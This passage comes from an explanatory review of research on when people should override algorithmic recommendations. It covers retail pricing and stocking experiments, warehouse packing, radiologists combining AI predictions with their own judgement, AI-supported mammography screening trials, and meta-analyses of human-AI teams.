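Merchants raised profit by 5% here, while car-parts merchants in the earlier experiment lowered it by nearly 6%, because the two experiments covered different products. The earlier one included only products that the tool recommended dropping, so a merchant could override the tool only by keeping a product, and most of these products were old. The later one covered a wider range, including many products that the tool did not recommend dropping.

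The merchants' task also changed, from overruling the final decision in the earlier experiment to correcting one input in the later one and letting the algorithm work out the stock. The later task resembles that of a loan officer who supplies soft information and lets the model weigh the rest. The change of task may have caused the better results, which would be a useful lesson for companies, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of override on the same products.

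### Discounts that follow an old rule

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, holds clearance sales twice a year. In a controlled field test in 2008, a pricing model raised its clearance revenue by about 6% (Caro and Gallien, 2011). Zara then gave the model's weekly recommendations to managers who were each responsible for prices in one country, and let them make the final decision. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied why these managers so often departed from the recommendations.

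In Zara's winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where the company owned its stores followed 61% of price recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46%. When they didn't follow a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

Before they had the model, managers cut a price when the remaining stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge groups of products, because that left fewer prices to set. Cutting prices to clear stock can reduce revenue. Suppose a country has 100 coats left and could sell 70 of them at €50 or all 100 at €30. Selling 70 brings in €3,500, which is €500 more than selling all 100.

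Managers still seemed to be following the old rule. They were about 1 percentage point more likely to override the model for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price to set raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points. Franchise managers were slightly less likely to override when they had more prices to set.

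The managers' pay depended on revenue, so their interests matched the model's goal. A change to the screen is further evidence that they overrode recommendations out of habit. In 2011 Zara began showing managers a measure of their revenue, with no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier, and franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to the other managers. The new figure contained no information about local customers, so if the overrides had been based on local knowledge, managers would have had little reason to make fewer of them.

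Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not set out to measure what the overrides cost. Adherence and revenue both rose between 2010 and 2013, but other things also changed, and some of the overrides may have been good.

### Blocking price cuts at an online retailer

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to set a price for each product in each country every week, and category managers can lower it further. These managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it shows up in the data. But they always choose the same discount for every country, because they have too many products and markets to price each one separately.

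*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando secretly blocked managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the company. For each discount, Zalando first estimated the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, and ranked the discounts by the difference.

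A pilot covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and included only the worst half of the discounts on this ranking. Blocking these discounts raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because the starting profit was probably small, as some of these products would otherwise have lost money.

The main experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked discounts regardless of their rank. On products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no significant change. But blocking the discounts in the better half of the ranking reduced profit, so those overrides had been worth making. Blocking those in the worse half seemed to increase profit, as in the pilot, although this time the increase was not statistically significant.

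Following every recommendation would therefore not clearly have raised Zalando's profit on average, and accepting every override would have kept some that lost money. But each experiment lasted only about two weeks. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price may need a deeper discount later, and the profit figures may not include that cost.

Zalando used its own forecasts to identify the good overrides, so it already had data suggesting that these discounts would be profitable. One reason the algorithm hadn't chosen them is that the company limits how far it can move a price in one week, while managers could exceed that limit. Huelden and colleagues think this helps to explain the results. If so, some of the managers' value came from their authority to make a large change rather than their feel for fashion, and the company might get part of that value by loosening the limit when a manager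 and the forecast agree.

Business customers often negotiate prices with a salesperson, and the problem with salespeople's pricing may be inconsistency. Huelden and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of salespeople's own past pricing and gave them its recommendations, and profits rose. Because the model had learned from the salespeople's decisions, it may have helped mainly by applying their judgement more consistently, as Cowgill suggested for the algorithm that learned from résumé screeners.

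Price overrides can also affect later recommendations. According to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), Cohen and his co-authors argue that overrides change the sales data the algorithm learns from. If a manager always discounts raincoats in April, the algorithm has no data on how many would have sold at full price. An experiment that compares two weeks of sales will not measure this effect.

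### Packing instructions

Warehouse workers can see and touch the goods, so they often have information that an algorithm lacks. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm specified which items to put in which box, and in what order. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower.

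Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution because she knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a jacket will squash flat. In a complexity deviation, she is reluctant to follow an instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement, so she uses a bigger box.

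Alibaba adjusted its algorithm rather than forbidding deviations. The new version predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages. Orders went at random to the new algorithm or the old one. Sun and colleagues found that, for the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%. The old instructions used space well on paper but took too little account of the workers who had to follow them. The overrides were useful evidence of this, even when the packer had no better plan.

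### Which overrides help

Overrides seem to help most when the algorithm has little data and the person has a specific reason to expect something different. Merchants did best on new products in both spare-parts experiments. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of field data from a large retailer, likewise reports that managers improved forecasts when sales history was short or uncertainty was high, and made them worse when others in the business pressured them or they had the wrong incentives.

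Overrides tend to do harm when people apply a routine, such as clearing the shelves, charging one price everywhere or nudging a forecast upwards. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field study of shop orders, managers repeatedly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. This suggests they acted more from habit than from knowledge, since a manager with local information would sometimes agree with the system's timing.

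An override's direction is a less reliable guide to whether it helps. In the forecasting studies, cutting a sales forecast usually improved it. But Zara's managers were acting on similar pessimism about sales when they cut prices for fear of unsold stock, and many of those cuts probably lost money. An override's size is no more reliable. Large changes to forecasts did better than small ones, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a study by Tan and Staats in which departures from a prescribed process helped only when they were small.

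The studies disagree most about whether managers have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets find little sign of it in 147,000 forecasts, while Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele find that merchants' changes corrected real errors and raised profit. The difference may come partly from what each study measures. The forecasting analysis measures the share of products that the changes helped, so a cheap bolt counts as much as an expensive gearbox. In the spare-parts experiment, a fifth of the products produced nearly all the extra profit. Merchants could therefore raise profit by improving decisions on a few valuable products, even if their changes did nothing useful for most of the others.

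## The case for giving each case to a person or a machine: radiology

In the spare-parts experiments, merchants did well on new products but did little good, or some harm, on established ones. A retailer that knew this could let merchants decide about new products and follow the algorithm on the rest. This is an example of delegation, in which an organisation assigns each case to whichever is likely to do best: a person alone, the algorithm alone, or a person who sees the algorithm's prediction.

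People who favour delegation accept that humans often have useful private information, but worry that they may combine it badly with a machine's prediction. Someone who does this can reach a worse answer than she would have reached alone. It may then be better to hide the prediction from her or to let the machine decide without her.

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from radiologists, who interpret medical scans. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. A radiologist can check the patient's notes for a cough, but an algorithm trained only on images cannot.

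### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the likelihood of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

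The researchers always showed the radiologists the X-ray, and varied whether they also showed them an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each abnormality. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

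Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the study mostly compares each radiologist's own readings under different conditions. A group of 159 read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how seeing a prediction changes a radiologist's judgment about a particular patient.

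The study also needed a right answer for every patient. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, which is the selective labels problem again. So five experienced chest specialists at another hospital read every case, and the study counted a patient as having an abnormality if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

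This solves the problem of missing outcomes, but it measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. The experts also saw the clinical history, so participants who saw it had the same information as the experts they were judged against. This may overstate the value of the history and understate the AI's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, including one limited to cases where the experts clearly favored one answer.

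### What the predictions did

The main results cover two broad abnormalities: cloudy areas in the lungs, and problems with the heart or the middle of the chest. When comparing a patient who had an abnormality with one who didn't, the AI gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time. By this measure it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by following it. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate reached 88%, which suggests that the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

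When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the experts' answers. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to those answers. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions. Offering some of them a chance to win $120 for accurate answers made no significant difference.

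The average effect combines improvements in some cases with harm in others. Seeing the AI's prediction improved radiologists' estimates when the predicted chance of an abnormality was below 20%, but made them worse when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved the estimates of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. The study had too few patients with predictions above 80% to draw strong conclusions about those cases.

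A radiologist who understood the predictions would not, on average, do worse with them in any of these groups, because she could ignore the uninformative ones. The harm therefore suggests that radiologists were misusing the predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues tried to find out how.

### Counting the same evidence twice

They use a formula for how a radiologist changes her mind when she sees a prediction:

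$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid s^A,s^H)}{p(\omega=0\mid s^A,s^H)} = b\,\log\frac{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=1,\tilde s)}{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=0,\tilde s)} + d\,\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid s^H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid s^H)}$$

Here ω is 1 if the patient has the abnormality and 0 if not, *s^A* is the AI's prediction, and *s^H* is everything the radiologist has learned on her own. Her beliefs are *p*, and the correct probabilities are π. The left side is her final view, written as log odds. The last term is her view before she saw the prediction. The middle term is the evidence in the prediction, meaning how much more often the AI produces that prediction for patients with the abnormality than for those without.

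*s̃* stands for what she takes into account when she judges that evidence. She should set it equal to *s^H*, which means asking how much the prediction adds to what she already knows. A perfect reasoner does this and gives both terms full weight, so *b* = *d* = 1.

Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own, so that *b* is less than *d*. Automation bias is the reverse. Signal dependence neglect means leaving *s̃* empty, which treats the AI's prediction as if it came from a separate source even though the radiologist and the AI used the same X-ray.

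Suppose 20% of patients have a cloudy lung, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients who have the condition as in those who don't. This raises her odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also predicts 50%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by four again and reaches 4 to 1, or 80%.

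The same mistake can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose instead that the AI predicts 40%, because it detects both the shadow and a fine texture around it that she missed, which makes the condition less likely. The prediction takes account of everything she saw plus the texture, so she should lower her estimate from 50% to 40%. But 40% is twice the rate among all patients, so on its own the prediction raises the odds of the condition from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. If she applies this factor to her own even odds, she ends up at 73%.

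Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists did treat the predictions as independent evidence, but gave them only about a quarter of the weight they would deserve if they were (*b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88). With these weights, the radiologist in the example multiplies her odds by 2.67 to the power 0.26, or 1.29, and goes from 50% to 56%. Her automation neglect limits the error caused by treating the prediction as independent. Urging her to trust the AI more would push her back towards 73%, unless she also learned to ask what information the prediction already reflected.

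Double counting can explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm, but automation neglect alone can't. A radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so if she changes her decision, she changes it to the one that all the evidence supports. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how far each radiologist should have adjusted her estimate for each patient, and how far she would have adjusted it if she double-counted.

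| Comparison of the two movements | Share of readings | Change in distance from experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, double counting goes no further | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, double counting goes further | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Opposite directions | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a minus sign means the AI helped. The average effect was close to zero because the gains in a quarter of readings roughly canceled the losses in the rest.

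The model correctly predicts the direction of all three effects but predicts much smaller effects than those observed, such as −0.018 instead of −0.095, so double counting probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers had not preregistered their method for choosing between models. They also had to infer what each radiologist saw in an image from the probabilities she reported for it. They ruled out one simple alternative, that radiologists only ever raise their estimates because they worry about being sued, by showing that radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong.

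A loan officer makes the same kind of mistake by marking an applicant down for a fall in cash that the model has already counted. The chest X-ray study is more direct evidence that professionals make this mistake, because the researchers could compare the same person's judgement of the same case with and without the prediction.

### How to divide the cases

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital could use the AI's prediction to decide who should handle each X-ray. For every level of the prediction *s^A*, Agarwal and colleagues choose the arrangement τ (the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI) that gives the lowest value of

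$$m\,V_\tau(s^A) + C_\tau.$$

*V* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed abnormalities. A false alarm counts as half a miss, the typical weight implied by the radiologists' recommendations. The dollar cost of a miss is *m*. *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time, set at $10 a patient whether or not the radiologist uses the AI, and at zero when the AI decides alone.

The next table uses invented values of *V* for one X-ray with a low prediction and one with an uncertain prediction.

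| AI's prediction | Who decides | Expected misses | Total cost if a miss costs $1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AI alone | 0.03 | **$30** | **$3** |
| 5% | Radiologist alone | 0.05 | $60 | $15 |
| 5% | Radiologist with AI | 0.04 | $50 | $14 |
| 45% | AI alone | 0.30 | $300 | **$30** |
| 45% | Radiologist alone | 0.22 | **$230** | $32 |
| 45% | Radiologist with AI | 0.25 | $260 | $35 |

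The AI handles the 5% case whether the harm from a miss is low or high. In the 45% case, hiring the radiologist is worthwhile only if that harm is high, and she does better without seeing the AI's prediction.

The real results for cloudy lungs follow this pattern. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As misses become more expensive, radiologists take on more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The division that minimises errors is more accurate than having an unassisted radiologist read every case, and it saves $4.90 of the $10 spent on each patient. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

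However, nobody has run a hospital this way. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the gains using readings by radiologists who knew nothing about delegation. A radiologist who knows she receives only the cases that are difficult for the AI might expect more disease and read the scans differently. They also calculated the gains for one abnormality at a time. If the AI can safely rule out a cloudy lung but a radiologist still has to check the heart, the hospital saves much less of her time.

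Some radiologists may also benefit more from the AI's predictions than others. In the experiment, 48% did better on average with the predictions than without them. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work on their data in which neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would gain, though radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. Participants also got no feedback on their readings. Radiologists might learn when to rely on the AI after months of working with it, which would weaken the case for withholding its predictions.

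### How breast screening uses AI

Screening programmes have tried a milder form of delegation. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and recall women with suspicious findings for more tests. Most scans show no cancer and breast radiologists are in short supply, so programmes want radiologists to spend less time on scans that are almost certainly normal.

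The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, commercial software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists turned on these marks at the end of each reading.

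The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so of scans as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI's output determined how many people looked at a scan and influenced what they looked for, but a radiologist, or two together at a consensus meeting, always made the final decision about whether to recall the woman.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan, and either could use viewing software with AI. The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist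 to reconsider. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

The software showed radiologists no prediction for the remaining scans, about which the AI was not confident. This fits the chest X-ray results, where uncertain predictions were the ones that did harm. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of old mammograms in which dividing cases in a similar way worked better than using either the AI or the radiologists alone.

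### What happened to detection and workload

| | Sweden, with AI | Sweden, without AI | Germany, with AI | Germany, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In Sweden, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, and false alarms barely changed (772 compared with 765). They also needed 44% fewer readings, because one radiologist was enough for most scans. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

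Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does her no good. A better test is whether fewer women are diagnosed between screening rounds with a cancer the screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the Swedish women for these interval cancers and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or 12% fewer with AI.

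That fall could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the fall was not statistically significant but still takes the trial as confirming that AI has a role in screening.

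Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and about 82 interval cancers, and the other group had 262 and about 93. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the rest would probably have been found at the next round, and finding them earlier is still useful, but finding a cancer that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity. The strongest result is that the number of readings by radiologists fell by nearly half with no sign that women were less safe.

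The German figures are less secure because nobody assigned scans at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some preferred it for scans already tagged as normal. They read the more suspicious ones in their usual viewer, partly because it had a better zoom. The figures in the table adjust for this by comparing scans with similar AI predictions and the same pairs of radiologists. Before the adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4. The claim that AI didn't increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment being right. The researchers checked it in several ways and got similar answers. (Some of them worked for the company that makes the software.)

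Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on scans the AI tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study couldn't measure reading times without AI, so the difference isn't evidence that the AI saved time.

### Why screening gains don't show the value of overrides

Both studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, so they measure augmentation. Neither had a group in which the AI decided every case, so they can't show whether overrides did more good than harm. The Swedish trial also changed the number of readers when it introduced the AI, so it can't separate the two effects.

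Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. But the AI took over only the first stage of reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans that the AI scored as risky went to a consensus conference, so radiologists still helped decide whether to recall a woman. The radiologists who did the first readings couldn't see the AI's results, so they couldn't override them.

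The screening studies do contain some information about individual overrides. In Sweden, the AI flagged 655 women's scans as extra high risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues take this to show how important it is that radiologists make the final decision. Recalling all of the flagged women would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 made. But the women who weren't recalled had no further tests at that point, so we can't tell from the number of recalls avoided how many cancers the radiologists dismissed.

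German radiologists faced the same uncertainty when they rejected alerts. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts in the AI group, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for cancers, but plan to find out from later screening rounds.

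We can say more about overrides in the other direction, where radiologists recalled women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal. Of the 1,905 women recalled this way in the AI group, 20 had cancer and 1,885 did not, which is about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. By the break-even rule, these overrides were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would accept that it is, but the rate is much worse than for recalls in general, which produced about six false alarms per cancer.

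Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. This arrangement resembles the chest X-ray study's recommendation that AI alone handle the cases it classifies as normal with high confidence.

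But this is a simulation, and it assumes radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before. Without the easy scans, cancer would be more than twice as common among the ones they saw. They might become more alert, or recall more healthy women because they expected to find more disease.

### When the AI's reading is wrong

On average, radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight, but the weight varied among them, so some may have relied on the AI too much.

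In breast screening, a radiologist who reads hundreds of scans a week, nearly all of them normal, may look less carefully at one that the software has already tagged as normal. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study behaved similarly when they had a more accurate algorithm.

The German data allow a rough check, because the software made predictions for every scan but radiologists in the control group reported without using the AI viewer. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classed as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891 such scans. At the control group's rate they would have found about 36, so the "normal" tag may have caused them to miss around 16 cancers.

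The numbers are small, and there are other explanations. Radiologists could see the tags in their list of scans before they chose a viewer, so the scans in the two groups may have differed. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more women whose scans were classed as normal (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8), which we would not expect if the tag had made them careless. Even if all 16 missed cancers were real, they would be far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert.

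In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers overall than those without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). Chance could easily produce a difference this size. Lobular cancers can also be hard to see on a mammogram, and if the AI gave them low scores, only one radiologist would have read the scan, and she would have expected it to be normal. However, Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign that the AI scores these cancers too low.

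The two programmes tried to manage the risk in different ways. The German software showed its alerts only after a radiologist had made her own judgement, so an alert could prompt her to look again but could not affect her first impression. The Swedish trial showed radiologists the risk score from the start, to create what its designers call a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists dismiss doubtful findings more readily on low-risk scans and less readily on high-risk ones.

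This can work well when the score is right, because cancer is much rarer among low-risk scans. But when the score is wrong, the same bias makes a radiologist more likely to dismiss a cancer, and in the Swedish trial a second radiologist usually would not have read the scan.

The difference between marks and probabilities may also help explain why AI improved breast screening but not the reading of chest X-rays. A mark shows the radiologist where to look, so she can check whether it points to something new or to a shadow she has already considered. A probability doesn't let her check this, which makes it easier to count the same shadow twice. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the quality of the AI and how rare the disease was, and neither compared marks with probabilities directly.

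## Whether pooled experiments predict what happens in workplaces

Most field studies of overrides cover a single company or court, and few measure what would have happened if everyone had followed the algorithm. There are far more laboratory experiments, and many do test the algorithm alone. A manager deciding how much discretion to allow could look up the average result of a hundred experiments, but she would need to know whether it applies to her staff.

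Psychologists were pooling comparisons of this kind long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula predicted at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average across 136 studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) looked at hiring and university admissions. It found that combining the information on job applicants by formula, rather than by expert judgement, improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

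These results are good evidence that formulas weigh facts better than people do, but they don't cover overrides. Studying overrides requires experiments that also test people who see the algorithm's answer before they decide.

### What the 106 experiments measured

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The papers also had to be in English and give enough statistics to calculate effect sizes. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a task or scored it in several ways. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

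The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average score with AI} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

*J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for a tendency to overstate effects in small samples. In the fake-review experiment, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 10 percentage points, *g* for people with the AI is about −0.4 compared with the AI alone and about +1.4 compared with people alone. If the standard deviation was 20 points, the same 4-point loss relative to the AI would give a *g* of only −0.2.

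The average *g* against the better of the two parties was −0.23, a small effect by convention. If the standard deviation were 10 points, this would be a loss of 2.3 points. The table gives the averages for three baselines, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect sizes | Against the better of the two | Against people alone | Against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (370) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
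| AI stronger alone (249) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| People stronger alone (121) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Decision tasks (336) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creation tasks (34) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |

(Some figures that ought to match, such as 0.46 and 0.40 where people were stronger, differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

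Participants chose among options or gave a number in decision tasks, and produced something open-ended, such as a piece of text, in creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can do well. The AI in these experiments was also weak at creation tasks, since people using it did far better than the AI did alone.

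### The average says little about overrides

The comparison with AI alone measures whether giving a person the final say makes an algorithm's decisions worse. The average effect in that comparison is positive, at 0.30, although the interval just includes zero. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with the AI beat the AI alone in 52% of the 315 comparisons. The −0.23 that people often cite as evidence of harm comes from a different comparison.

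So these experiments show that overrides did harm where the AI performed better than people and brought a large benefit where people performed better, but they don't show harm on average. A company that knows its algorithm is more accurate than its staff should take the −0.53 seriously, but many companies don't know this because they have never tested their staff without the algorithm.

The published result is less favourable because it compares advised staff with the better of staff alone and the algorithm alone, and which of them is better is known only afterwards. Suppose a company has two equally common tasks. Its staff alone get 80% right on the first and 70% on the second, while the algorithm gets 70% and 80%. With the algorithm's advice, staff get 82% and 77%, an average of 79.5%. That is slightly below the 80% the company would get by using the better party for each task. But if the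 company doesn't know which party is better at which task and has to use the same one for both, it gets only 75%, whichever it chooses.

Chance makes the standard even harder to meet. Suppose people and the AI are each right 75% of the time when working alone, and the experiment measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 76.1%. If people working with the AI are also right 75% of the time, they will seem 1.1 points worse than "the better party" on average, a *g* of about −0.11 if the standard deviation is 10 points. This can't explain much of the loss in experiments where the AI was far ahead, but it might explain some of the overall average.

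In the fake-review experiment, the AI was far more accurate than the participants. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would get 730 right, while people with the final say would get 690, so their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones by 40. If they overrode the AI 200 times, 80 of those overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right only 54 times, so people had some idea of where the AI went wrong, but not enough to match its accuracy. For bird pictures, the same arithmetic gives 185 right overrides out of 200. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the difference came from how well participants could judge the reviews and pictures themselves.

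### How different the participants and tasks were

A participant judging a hotel review has only the text, which the AI also has. Most supporters of discretion would not expect her overrides to help, because their argument is about people who have information the algorithm lacks, such as the suppliers in the slider trial. Experimenters often remove such information on purpose so that people and the AI do the same task. Poor results for overrides in such experiments are weak evidence about workplaces where people know more than the algorithm.

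The participants were also often unlike professionals. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from experiments with crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. When the human and AI together were compared with the better of the two alone, the average effect was −0.29 for crowdworkers and −0.14 for everybody else, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Expertise doesn't seem to have helped much, since the average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. This may be because an expert who sees only what the AI sees has little to add.

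The stakes in the experiments were also usually lower than at work, but it isn't obvious that this made the results worse. When the Chinese lender tied its officers' pay to defaults, the officers seem to have relied less on the model, and they did worse on some kinds of loan.

Participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers were right. The average *g* against the better of the human or the AI alone was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

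The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. The average was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) with explanations alone. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check over time whether the AI is reliable. But no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the 0.30 average comes from only 24 effect sizes. Some workplaces do resemble the experiments without feedback. Recruiters in the hiring study, for example, got little feedback.

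Tasks with purely numerical data look more like lending or sales forecasting than the other tasks do, and their results are worse. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with an algorithm against the better of the person or the algorithm alone, and found an average effect of −1.08 on numerical tasks and 0.07 on tasks with images. The numerical average comes from only 24 effect sizes, but it fits the older finding that people weigh figures badly.

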